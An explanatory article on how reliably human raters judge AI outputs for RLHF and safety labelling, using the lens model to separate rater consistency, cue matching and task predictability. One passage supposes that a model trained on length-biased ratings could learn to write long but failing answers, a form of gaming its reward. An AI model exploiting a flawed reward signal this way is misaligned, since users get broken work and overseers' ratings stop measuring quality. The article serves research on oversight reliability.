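# Which AI oversight tasks human raters can reliably judge: a lens-model analysis

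## How human ratings train AI systems and what they are checked against

Companies that build AI systems pay human raters to compare, score or classify the systems' outputs. A rater might choose the better of two answers or decide whether a reply contains harmful advice. Developers train models on these judgments and also use them to test whether finished models behave as they should. Both uses assume that the raters are mostly right. The lens model, a method from the psychology of judgment, splits a judge's accuracy into parts that researchers can measure separately. To use it, researchers must first define what counts as an accurate rating.

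### From a choice on a screen to a changed model

The main training method that relies on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, usually a second language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Then they adjust the first model so that its answers receive higher scores from the reward model.

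In a hypothetical case, a user asks why a spreadsheet formula returns an error. Answer A is two lines long and gives a fix that works. Answer B is four friendly paragraphs that explain the formula well but give a fix that fails whenever a cell is empty. A rater reads both and prefers B.

Raters can often also record how much better the chosen response is. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, that forces a choice. Developers usually discard this margin and keep only the fact that B was chosen and A rejected. That record doesn't show whether the rater tried the formula.

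The reward model turns such records into scores by way of the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers B is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently scores A one point above B, which gives A a 73% chance of winning and B a 27% chance. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. The rater's vote for B produces a loss of 1.31, compared with 0.31 for a vote for A, and pushes the two scores nearly three times as hard in the opposite direction. The calculation is the same whether the rater's choice is right or wrong.

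InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, is the best-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs to compare. In the last stage, the team ran the language model on about 31,000 prompts that no person had labelled. The reward model scored every answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to favour high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Our rater's vote for B therefore makes the language model slightly more likely to give answers resembling B, including on other prompts. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the chosen and rejected pairs, but the vote matters just as much.

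To produce a safety label, a rater sees one output and answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it denigrates a protected class. A classifier trained on many such labels estimates the probability that new text is harmful, and an operator picks the threshold above which a filter blocks the text or removes it from a training set. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful text but also more harmless text. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes using safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content in the company's data.

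### What people still rate in 2026

Developers now use two substitutes alongside human ratings. In AI feedback, a language model ranks the responses. With verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical result matches the expected answer or code passes its tests. Both cost less than human ratings. Lambert describes a small contract for human preference data as costing around half a million dollars, with delivery over about six weeks, and notes that many new projects avoid the expense by using AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

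Some of the ranking used to train the latest models comes from people, but developers have not made public how much. Anthropic writes in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for its Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, synthetic data and data made with experienced professionals, but does not mention ratings by name.

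People remain most useful where no program can check the answer. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives the examples of judging which poem is better and which tone is kinder. Human preference judgments also have a market outside the laboratories. Arena, which grew out of a public website for comparing chatbots, reached an annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell preference tests to businesses.

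Human ratings now also shape the rules that machines use to score answers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model writes a rubric, a weighted list of things to look for, for each research question. It earns a reward when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. Two further rewards cover the rubric's format and an AI judge's opinion of its quality, so only the first reward reflects people's views of actual reports. The finished rubrics then provide the reward for training a report writer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to answers that nobody can check against a known truth, and trains both the rubric writer and the judge on recorded preferences. If raters favour long reports for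 being long, such a system could turn that habit into a written criterion such as "thoroughness", which would make it harder to recognise as a mistake.

### Consistent, agreed and right

Three properties of ratings are easy to confuse. Repeat reliability is whether a rater gives the same answer when shown the same item again. Inter-rater agreement is whether different raters give the same answer. Accuracy is whether the ratings match what they are supposed to match.

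If ten raters always pick the longer answer, they have perfect repeat reliability and inter-rater agreement, but all ten get the spreadsheet question wrong.

Developers mostly publish how often raters agree, because they can calculate it from the ratings alone. Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, from the same vendors but not given the screening test that the first group had passed, agreed 77.3% of the time. The higher agreement could mean that the unscreened raters judged better or that they relied on the same easy features, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell which.

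Agreement between raters constrains their accuracy only loosely, as a simple calculation (not in Ouyang and colleagues) shows. Assume that every comparison has one correct answer and that two raters agree on 72.6% of them. Where they disagree, exactly one is right, which adds 13.7 percentage points to their average accuracy. Where they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong, so their average accuracy can be anywhere from 13.7% to 86.3%. If the raters were equally accurate, were right more often than not, and made independent errors, the figure would be about 84%, but people who read the same instructions and see the same formatting can easily make the same mistakes. Disagreement also limits the accuracy of one rater who judges the same comparisons twice. A rater who reverses a fifth of their choices was wrong at least a tenth of the time, averaged over the two occasions.

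Four statistics for agreement recur in the literature:

- Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label.
- Kappa corrects that share for chance: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce (Cohen's version is for two raters, Fleiss's for more).
- The intraclass correlation, for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items, as opposed to differences between raters or noise.
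- Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with chance disagreement, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, and copes with any number of raters, missing ratings, and labels that are categories, ranks or numbers.

Correcting for chance matters a great deal for safety labels because harmful outputs are often rare. Two raters who each mark 5% of outputs as harmful at random will agree on 90.5% of items and have a kappa of zero. In a choice between two answers, chance agreement is about one half, so the 72.6% above corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45, leaving ties aside.

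### What a rating could be right about

Measuring a rating's accuracy requires a criterion, the fact or standard that the rating is supposed to match. Rating instructions often omit this criterion, and there are several candidates.

The clearest criterion for a rating is a checkable fact, such as whether a spreadsheet formula works on empty cells. Lambert describes how developers use such facts to build preference pairs automatically. They make a correct solution the chosen answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer, or they use code to check whether a poem starts every sentence with the letter g. Tasks with such a check need human raters less, so human ratings tend to be concentrated in tasks without one. Checkable facts also cover only part of most comparisons. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. A rater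 can therefore judge a pair correctly and still endorse a false answer.

Ratings can also be checked against a later outcome, such as whether the user's spreadsheet still works a month on, or whether somebody who followed the advice came to harm. This is often closest to what developers care about, but it is known only after the rating, if at all. Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions about whether the output contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. A rater can answer these from the text alone, but they are proxies for harm, and an output can pass all of them and still hurt someone.

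The narrower questions are close to a written policy, which is itself a criterion. A rating is right if it applies the policy correctly, even if the policy is bad. But policies don't cover every case, and someone has to decide the rest.

When the facts are slow or expensive to establish, as in medicine, researchers can check ratings against the judgment of an expert panel instead. But that judgment also consists of ratings, and even qualified psychiatrists can apply different standards to the same answer.

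The remaining standard is the rater's own settled preference, the choice they would make after reading both answers properly and thinking them over. It suits judgments of poems and tone of voice, and it still allows for error, since a tired rater can pick an answer they would not choose when rested. But Lambert argues that preferences drift during and after labelling and shift with context and framing, in which case there may be no settled preference to match. It is also unclear whose preference should count. The InstructGPT raters had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's guess at what the user wanted could be wrong.

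Rating criteria can change within a single project. Ouyang and colleagues had raters prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A rater who kept preferring useful but risky answers would have met the first criteria but not the second.

### Three roles for a rater

Which criterion applies depends on why the developer asks people for ratings. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles for these ratings, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

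Under extension, raters stand in for the system's designers and judge cases the designers have no time for. The right answer is whatever the designers would have said, so a rater can be wrong, and the designers have good reason to overrule ratings they disagree with. The natural check is to compare ratings with "gold" labels that the designers write themselves. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against job applicants if the applicants agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

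A rating used as evidence is a reason to believe something that holds independently of the designers. Sometimes that is a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. Raters can be wrong about a dose, so expertise matters, and agreement among raters is a relevant but fallible sign of truth. Sometimes it is what a community thinks, such as whether people find an expression offensive. The wording of the question then matters, because raters asked to predict what most people would find offensive can predict wrongly. Raters who report only their own reactions can't make that mistake, though as a sample they can still misrepresent the community.

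When raters serve as an authority, their ratings count because of who they are. They are a representative group with some standing to decide how the system should behave, rather like a small legislature, and there is no independent standard their decision must match. Coyne concludes that gold labels and agreement scores are both inappropriate here, because expressing disagreement is part of the group's purpose. He still requires a verdict about harmfulness to be a reasonable view of harmfulness. Within that limit, a rater can be wrong only by failing to match their own settled preference, for example by misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button.

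Real projects do not always fit a single role. Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants as evidence, partly because its researchers appealed to the wisdom of the crowd. Yet they also let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which looks at least as much like authority, and on that reading it makes little sense to call a worker's label mistaken. Instructions can also make the role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own values. He suggests that such vagueness may explain part of the low agreement that studies of rating often find, in which case some ratings that look careless are correct answers to different questions.

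Coyne's remedy is to split a rating into separate dimensions, each with its own role. A rating of whether the spreadsheet fix works is evidence about a fact. How chatty the explanation should be is for the designers to decide, so it falls under extension. One of his examples shows that even a single prompt can need this split. Who won the 2020 US election is a fact, but Coyne considers whether an assistant should answer the question or decline to be a decision that calls for democratic input. A rater who can only choose the better answer overall settles all such questions with one click, and the accuracy of that click is undefined until the developer specifies which question it was meant to answer.

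## The lens model equation and a worked example

Even when a developer has specified the question, the rater usually cannot observe the answer directly. A rater comparing two spreadsheet fixes sees the formulas, the explanations and perhaps a test result, and has to infer from these whether each fix works. The lens model describes this kind of inference.

### Judge and world as two functions of the same cues

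Egon Brunswik, an Austro-Hungarian psychologist, developed the lens model to study visual perception. People cannot perceive an object's size or distance directly, so they infer it from cues such as colour, clarity and the image on the retina, any of which can mislead. The cues stand between the object and the judgment much as a lens stands between an object and its image. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) credits this comparison to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. Brunswik added the experiments and measurement, in which Heider had little interest.

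The usual diagram puts the cues in a column between the criterion on the left and the judgment on the right, with a line joining each cue to each side. The left-hand line shows how strongly the cue is related to the criterion, and the right-hand line shows how strongly it is related to the judgment. For a rater judging spreadsheet fixes, a failed test might have a strong line on the left and a weak one on the right, while the length of the explanation might have the reverse. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, describe the judgment and the criterion as two separate functions of the same cues, so accuracy depends on how closely the functions match.

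Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, applied the model to clinical psychology in 1955. Ten clinicians had estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between their estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47. Hammond also fitted a formula to predict the IQ scores from the inkblot cues. According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, the best weighting of the four most valid cues reached a correlation of only 0.479. The typical clinician therefore did about as well as those four cues allowed.

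### Two regressions and the equation

In 1964 Hursch, Hammond and Hursch turned the diagram into an equation, and Tucker simplified it that same year into the form researchers still use. It starts from two linear regressions on the same $k$ cues, over the same set of items:

$$Y_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

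Here $Y_e$ is the criterion and $Y_s$ is the rater's judgment. Each variable has its average subtracted, so the equations have no constant terms. The weight $\beta_{e,j}$ is how much the criterion changes per unit of cue $j$ when the other cues stay the same, and $\beta_{s,j}$ is how much the judgment changes. Least squares chooses each set of weights to minimize the sum of squared errors. The weighted sums $\hat Y_e$ and $\hat Y_s$ are the two rules' predictions, and the errors $\varepsilon_e$ and $\varepsilon_s$ are the differences between the actual values and those predictions.

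Achievement is the correlation between $Y_e$ and $Y_s$, so the derivation begins with their covariance. Each variable is a prediction plus an error, which gives four pieces:

$$\text{cov}(Y_e, Y_s) = \text{cov}(\hat Y_e, \hat Y_s) + \text{cov}(\hat Y_e, \varepsilon_s) + \text{cov}(\varepsilon_e, \hat Y_s) + \text{cov}(\varepsilon_e, \varepsilon_s)$$

The two middle pieces are zero. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every cue in the regression, because if any correlation remained, a different weight would predict better. The other regression's prediction is a weighted sum of the same cues, so the errors are uncorrelated with it too.

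Dividing by the standard deviations of $Y_e$ and $Y_s$ turns the covariance into a correlation. The covariance of the two predictions is their correlation, $G$, times their standard deviations. $R_e^2$ is the share of the criterion's variance that the cues account for, so the standard deviation of $\hat Y_e$ divided by that of $Y_e$ is $R_e$. The same step on the rater's side gives $R_s$. The errors hold the remaining shares of the variance, $1-R_e^2$ and $1-R_s^2$, and correlate with each other at $C$. The result is the lens model equation:

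$$r_a = G \, R_e \, R_s + C \sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Environmental predictability, $R_e$, is a property of the task. It is near 1 when the visible features predict the right answer almost perfectly and near 0 when they barely predict it. Rater consistency, $R_s$, is 1 when a weighted sum of the cues reproduces every judgment, and it falls when the rater treats similar items differently. Matching, $G$, is the achievement the rater would reach if $R_e$ and $R_s$ were both 1. A rater who consistently applies the wrong rule has a high $R_s$ and a low $G$. Because these three components multiply, moderate weaknesses in all three greatly reduce achievement. If each is 0.8, achievement is only 0.51.

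Residual agreement, $C$, is positive when something outside the two linear rules moves the criterion and the judgment together. It might be a cue that the researcher never coded, or two cues that matter only in combination. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, leave the $C$ term out of their version of the equation because it is usually small. Dhami and Mumpower call $R_e$ and $R_s$ upper limits on achievement, which is strictly true only when the $C$ term is zero or negative, because a rater who picks up an uncoded cue can do better than the best rule for the coded ones.

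The lens model equation can show how judges differ in their use of cues, which a plain accuracy score does not. In 1963 Grebstein compared three groups of clinicians, from naive to sophisticated, who predicted 30 patients' IQ scores from ten inkblot cues, and concluded that experience did not improve performance. A year later, Hammond and his colleagues reanalysed the data in the first use of the equation. Dhami and Mumpower report that the groups had similar $R_s$ and $C$, but the more sophisticated clinicians had higher $G$, meaning that the weights they gave the cues were closer to the cues' actual relationship with the patients' IQ scores.

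### When a second rater takes the criterion's place

Nothing in the derivation requires $Y_e$ to be the truth. It can be another rater's judgments of the same items, in which case the equation describes agreement:

$$r_{12} = G_{12} \, R_{s1} \, R_{s2} + C_{12} \sqrt{1-R_{s1}^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_{s2}^2}$$

$G_{12}$ is now the correlation between the two raters' rules, and the product includes both raters' consistencies. In a similar case in Hammond's 1955 paper, a medic and a psychologist had judged how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. There was no record of the true responses, so Hammond compared the two judges' regression models instead. Developers who collect preferences without a criterion can likewise compare raters only with each other.

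Two raters can use the same rule and still disagree. If their rules are identical, both have an $R_s$ of 0.8, and $C_{12}$ is zero, their judgments correlate at only 0.64. Researchers in Hammond's tradition call this false disagreement. In false agreement, raters with different rules reach similar judgments because their cues tend to occur together. For example, one rater might reward citations and another length. If longer answers have more citations, neither rater will notice that their rules differ.

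The derivation also assumes that both regressions use the same cues. This assumption fails when, for example, a specialist reads the test log and a layperson sees only the finished answer, and the middle covariances may then not be zero. *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* (Stewart, 1976) extends the equation to such cases.

### Yes/no labels and paired choices

The original equation suits numerical scores, whereas safety raters mostly answer yes or no. Researchers can code the answers as 1 and 0 and run the same linear regressions, but these can predict values below 0 or above 1. *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria* calls linear regression "not optimal" for such data and compares it with alternatives. One is logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes. Another adjusts each yes or no by the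 judge's stated confidence, which gives something like a numerical score.

With logistic regression, the two middle covariances survive because a predicted probability is a curved function of the cues, so errors that don't correlate with the cues can still correlate with the probability. Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013) therefore use an equation with four terms in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*. They replace $R_e$ and $R_s$ with ratios of the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities to that of the actual labels. Their study also shows that the method needs a lot of data. They asked 97 nurses whether patients were at risk of acute deterioration, using 20 different cases and five cues. The estimates were so unstable that they had to drop the patient's level of consciousness, the cue that overlapped most with the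 others.

A yes/no label also depends on where the rater draws the line. If 5% of outputs are harmful and a rater flags 10%, including every harmful one, the correlation between labels and truth is only 0.69. *The Bifocal Lens Model and Equation*, a medical extension of the model, addresses a related problem. It analyses a clinician's judgment of risk and the decision to treat as separate steps, then measures how closely they are associated. Applied to safety labelling, this would mean asking raters how harmful an output is as well as whether to block it.

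For paired comparisons, each cue becomes a difference between the two answers, such as "B is 200 words longer and fails one more test", and a logistic regression on these differences predicts the choice. This is the Bradley–Terry formula from reward modelling, with a weighted sum of named cues in place of a neural network's score.

The experiments reviewed in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) give limited support to a rival account of how people choose. In this account, instead of weighing and adding cues, a person checks the most valid cue first and stops as soon as one cue favours either option. More than half the participants chose this way only under tight constraints, such as having to pay to look up each cue. Otherwise, most people weighed several cues together.

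To convert a correlation into a percentage of correct choices, assume that the rater's impression of an answer and its true quality follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation $r$, and that the developer draws pairs at random. The differences in impression and in quality between two answers then also correlate at $r$. The rater chooses correctly whenever the two differences have the same sign, which happens with probability

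$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0 gives 50%, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 67%. If $r$ is the correlation between two raters' impressions, the same formula gives the percentage of pairs on which they agree.

### Three invented rating tasks

The three tasks below are hypothetical, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic plain.

In Task A, raters compare two summaries of a one-page memo, with the memo open beside them. They look for missing points and invented ones. These two kinds of error almost completely determine which summary is more faithful, but the work is tedious and raters don't weigh the errors consistently.

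In Task B, raters compare two pieces of code. The test report beside each piece is nearly enough to tell which works better, but the raters judge mostly by the length and polish of the accompanying explanation, and they do so very consistently.

In Task C, raters read two pieces of advice for back pain and say which would leave the user in less pain after three months. They weight the visible features sensibly and consistently, but the text contains only weak clues to the outcome.

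We assume that $C$ is zero throughout and that the raters within a task apply the same rule with equal consistency. Two raters' impressions then correlate at $R_s \times R_s$.

| Task | $G$ | $R_e$ | $R_s$ | Achievement | Choices that are right | Correlation between raters | Choices on which raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: uneven work | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 72% | 0.64 | 72% |
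| B: wrong cues | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 55% | 0.81 | 80% |
| C: weak evidence | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 58% | 0.81 | 80% |

A developer who looked only at agreement would keep Tasks B and C and worry about Task A, although A is the only task where the ratings are much better than a coin toss. Agreement can mislead in this way because, when raters share a rule, it depends only on $R_s$ and not on $G$ or $R_e$.

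Showing the same pairs to one rater twice does not help either. If the inconsistency is random, raters agree with themselves as often as they agree with a colleague, so repeat reliability would also be 72%, 80% and 80%. The book *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, recommends "noise audits", in which several people judge the same cases separately to measure how much they disagree. Doherty and colleagues point out that nothing in the book corresponds to $G$. Task B would do better than Task A in a noise audit.

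Removing rater inconsistency helps Task A much more than Tasks B and C. Averaging the scores of many raters, or replacing a rater with a statistical model of their own rule, in effect sets $R_s$ to 1. This raises Task A from 72% to 80%, but Task B only from 55% to 56% and Task C from 58% to 59%. Task B improves more when the raters learn to read the test report, and a $G$ of 0.9 would raise it to 76%. Perfect matching and perfect consistency together would raise Task C only to 60%, so any further gain has to come from better evidence.

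Agreement between raters sets only an upper limit on their accuracy, because raters who share a rule cannot have an achievement above $R_s$ while $C$ is zero. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues did not apply the lens model to that figure, but doing so gives a correlation of about 0.65 between raters and, if they shared one rule, an $R_s$ of about 0.81. Their accuracy could then be anything from 50% to 80%, depending on $G$ and $R_e$, or below 50% if their rule tended to favor the worse response. The 80% limit is below the 84% that independent errors would allow because pairs of nearly equal quality are hard for everyone, so raters tend to make mistakes on the same pairs.

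These results assume that $C$ is zero. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average $C$ of 0.03 when experimenters gave judges the cues, but 0.13 when judges had to identify the cues themselves, as someone reading a chatbot's answer does. A $C$ of 0.13 would raise accuracy on Task C from 58% to about 60%. A larger value would raise it more, and nobody can rule one out without a criterion.

### What a linear analysis can miss

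$R_e$ measures how well the coded cues predict the criterion, and a person working from the material itself may be able to predict it better. In Hammond's inkblot data, the clinicians' median achievement rose from 0.47 to 0.64 when they could also read what the patients had said during the test, well above the 0.479 possible with the four coded cues. Likewise, a researcher who codes only length, formatting and number of citations will find a low $R_e$ for a task that a careful reader could do well. A small sample can also inflate $R_e$. With ten cues and only 30 patients, as in Grebstein's data, even meaningless cues would produce an $R_e$ of nearly 0.6 by chance, so the 0.79 that Hammond and his colleagues calculated for that task is probably too high.

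Errors in the criterion also lower $R_e$. If the expert labels used as the truth are noisy, the evidence will look weaker than it is. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) corrected the results of 31 studies for measurement error and for the splitting of scales into two categories, and the component values rose.

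A low $R_s$ can have causes other than inconsistency. Suppose a rater thinks 300 words is ideal, marks answers down equally for being longer or shorter, and always gives the same answer the same score. If the answers are spread evenly around 300 words and length is the only coded cue, the best straight line is flat and $R_s$ is zero. If the true scores follow the same pattern, $R_e$ is also zero, $C$ is 1 and the rater is perfectly accurate. The equation still holds, but someone who took $R_s$ as a measure of consistency would wrongly conclude that the rater was guessing. Adding the squared distance from 300 words as a cue largely fixes this, but the researcher has to think of including it.

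Having a rater judge the same items twice helps to show whether a low $R_s$ comes from inconsistency or from a regression that misses part of the rater's rule. When a rater's errors are random, $R_s$ cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between the two rounds of ratings. A rater whose rounds correlate at 0.81 could have an $R_s$ as high as 0.9. If $R_s$ is only 0.5, the rater is probably using a cue or following a pattern that the regression leaves out.

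The regression also assigns each rater one fixed set of weights. Scholten and colleagues object that this cannot represent a person who is still learning which cues to trust. Such a rater gets a low $R_s$ even if every judgment was reasonable given what they knew at the time. Hammond later called his early emphasis on multiple regression a "sin of commission", since Brunswik's model doesn't require it.

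$G$ depends on the sample of items as well as on the rater. Suppose that only failed tests matter to the criterion, that the rater looks only at length, and that length and passing tests have a correlation of 0.9 in the sample. $G$ is 0.9 even though the rater ignores test results. A model trained on these ratings could learn to write long answers that fail, so that length no longer predicted test results in its new outputs. $G$ would then fall sharply, although the rater had not changed. This is one reason Brunswik wanted researchers to sample cases from the population they meant to draw conclusions about.

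The way cases are presented can also affect judgment. Yang and colleagues had nurses judge the same patients on paper and on a computerised mannequin in a mock ward. Achievement and $G$ were both lower with the mannequin, while consistency was about the same. Similarly, testing raters on tidy excerpts may overestimate how well they judge full transcripts.

Finally, a correlation does not change if a rater adds a constant to every score or stretches the scale. In a paired choice the constant cancels out, because it applies to both answers. With safety scores it does not. If a filter blocks outputs that score 5 or more on a seven-point scale of harm, a rater who is one point too lenient throughout can have an achievement of 1 and still let through everything that deserves a 5. The mean squared error (MSE) does register both faults. Comparing it with the error from always guessing the average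 gives a skill score, which is 1 for perfect ratings and 0 for ratings no better than that guess:

$$1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\sigma_e^2} = r_a^2 - \left(r_a - \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_e}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar Y_s - \bar Y_e}{\sigma_e}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the judgments and the criterion, and the bars mark their averages. The middle term penalizes spreading scores too widely or too narrowly, and the last penalizes being too harsh or too lenient on average. A rater with an achievement of 0.9 and the right spread, but with scores one standard deviation too low, has a skill of −0.2, which means that guessing the criterion's average every time would produce smaller errors.

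Stewart and Lusk combined a score of this kind with the lens model in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (1994). Their version includes the two biases and also separates how reliably a forecaster takes in information from how reliably they process it. In rating work, the first kind of reliability suffers when a rater misreads a test log, and the second when a rater reads the log correctly but weighs it inconsistently.

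Even this score penalizes equal errors in either direction equally. Karelaia and Hogarth doubt that this suits every real decision, and safety labelling shows why. Blocking a harmless chemistry question annoys a student, whereas passing instructions for a nerve agent could lead to deaths.

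## When human judges become accurate: task features and the evidence

The lens model equation separates the sources of a judge's errors, but it does not predict which tasks people will learn to judge well. Psychologists have offered several answers, mostly from research on professionals such as nurses, auditors and fire commanders. Lens-model studies since the 1950s cover hundreds of tasks, enough to test parts of these answers against measured values of $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$.

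### Four accounts of expert judgment

By the early 1990s, research on experts had produced two opposite pictures. Decision researchers kept finding flawed judgments, while cognitive scientists found experts to be competent and different from novices in nearly every respect. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the conflict to the choice of subjects. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and cognitive scientists had concentrated on static subjects such as physics. In his theory, competence depends on five components:

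- sufficient knowledge of the domain
- the psychological traits associated with experts
- the cognitive skills to make hard decisions
- the ability to use appropriate decision strategies
- a task with suitable characteristics

Shanteau thought earlier research had paid too little attention to the features of the task. A knowledgeable and skilled person could do badly simply because the task was unsuitable.

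*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) summarizes Shanteau's review of the evidence on expert performance. Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The first group's tasks tended to have predictable outcomes, good feedback and plenty of chances to practise. They also tended to involve static material, such as a grain sample, rather than something that changes while it is being examined, such as a psychiatric patient.

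Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be expert with "hard" data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. In *Expertise of Court Judges*, Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010) likewise argue for assessing experts on the specific tasks they perform, because general characteristics do not carry over from one domain to another.

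Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions under time pressure. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trustworthy intuition. First, the environment must contain valid cues, which are things a person could in principle identify that have a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, the person must have had the opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

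Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A trader predicting a share price fails the first condition, because the price already reflects any public information that would predict it. A task can have high validity even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as an example, since skilled players reliably find better bets even though they lose many of them.

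Robin Hogarth, who co-wrote the lens-model meta-analysis *Determinants of linear judgment*, distinguished kind learning environments from wicked ones by their feedback. In a kind environment, people get plentiful, accurate feedback, so experience teaches them the right lessons. In a wicked one, the feedback is missing or misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His record looked excellent, so he could not learn from it that his intuition was worthless.

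Hammond, who brought the lens model into clinical psychology, placed styles of thinking on a cognitive continuum from intuition to analysis, with most everyday judgment somewhere between. He placed tasks on a matching scale. Tasks with many overlapping cues, which a person takes in all at once and measures by eye, encourage intuition, while tasks with a few numerical cues and a known formula encourage analysis. Hammond expected people to judge best when their style of thinking suited the task. His theory predicts that raters will have trouble if they judge a spreadsheet formula by feel or score a poem by adding up points.

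### Where the accounts disagree

Shanteau's working definition of an expert depends on recognition by others in the profession. Kahneman and Klein explain that researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts the same way, provided that colleagues agree and some evidence of real success supports their opinion. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition use a harder standard, comparing the expert with the best statistical rule for the same information. An experienced clinician can be more accurate than every novice and still be less accurate than that rule. In lens-model terms, Klein's standard compares one person's $r_a$ with another's, while Kahneman's compares $r_a$ with $R_e$.

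Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, reject reputation as an essential part of expertise. They require superior performance that the person can reproduce, since a few good outcomes may be luck. This matters for rating work because, if every rater on a project favours long answers, colleagues may most respect the rater who favours them most reliably.

Confidence is no better as a guide. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt that he understood each of them. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it came from skill.

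The accounts also differ on whether changing material is harder to judge. Shanteau counted static material as an advantage, yet Klein's commanders judged fires well even though fires change by the minute. One way to reconcile the two is that change harms judgment mainly when it is unpredictable. A burning building at least follows physical regularities that commanders have seen many times.

Baseball scouts are a harder case for Kahneman and Klein, who expect talented people to develop skill eventually wherever the cues are valid and the feedback is good. They cite scouts and managers who had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed but still gave too much weight to appearance. Shanteau's theory can explain this, since the scouts may have lacked a suitable decision strategy, but it has five components and so can explain almost any failure.

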